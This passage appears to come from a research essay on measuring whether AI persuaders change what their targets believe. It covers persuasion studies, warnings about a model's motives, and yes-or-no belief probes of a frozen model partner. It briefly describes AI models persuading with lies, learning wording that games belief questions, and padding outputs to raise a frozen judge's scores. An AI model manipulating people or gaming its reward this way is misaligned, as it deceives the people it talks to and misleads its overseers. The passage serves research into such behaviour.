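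The result also depends on what it takes to persuade the new receiver. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared human targets with a rational bot that responded only to specific pieces of information. OpenAI's o3 model persuaded people in ways that would not have persuaded the bot. If o3 had trained with people and then failed to persuade the bot, that failure would not have shown that the people had not believed it.

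### Revealing the motive and measuring belief

A receiver who believes what it hears may still believe it after learning of the speaker's motive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, studied 3,208 Americans who talked to a model instructed to change their political views. A warning that such models may have motives to persuade, and may select information to suit those motives, reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent.

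About half of the effect therefore survived, although these people certainly had beliefs. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the model would argue, and this made no significant difference. A biased speaker can still make a good argument, so a rational listener need not ignore it. The effect of a believed lie should shrink after a warning, but it need not disappear.

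Even an unchanged effect would be ambiguous with a language model, because a frozen buyer may believe the seller but fail to see why a commission matters. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu et al., 2025) found that models have a basic sensitivity to speakers' motives but apply it less reliably in realistic settings. The experimenter should first check that the buyer discounts claims from biased speakers in simpler cases.

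Questioning the partner about its beliefs is a more direct test. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader with a frozen 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as its partner. After each of the partner's replies, they copied the conversation and added yes-or-no questions to the copy, such as whether the partner was now more open to the proposal. They subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect the conversation.

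Their questions measured openness and the quality of the persuasion, not belief in particular facts, but the method would also work for the bad product. The experimenter could ask the buyer before and after each message whether the product is good. If "take your time" raises the chance of a sale but not the chance that the buyer answers "yes", the phrase probably works through a quirk. If the lie raises both, belief is the more likely explanation, although the buyer might only be repeating the word "good".

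Liu and colleagues included changes in these answers in the persuader's reward, which helped it win full agreement in 52.5 per cent of test conversations, against 35.8 per cent for the best version trained without them. A test of belief would have to keep the questions out of the reward. Otherwise, the persuader could learn wording that changes the answers without changing what the partner believes, much as Gandhi and colleagues' models learned to raise their frozen judge's scores with padding.
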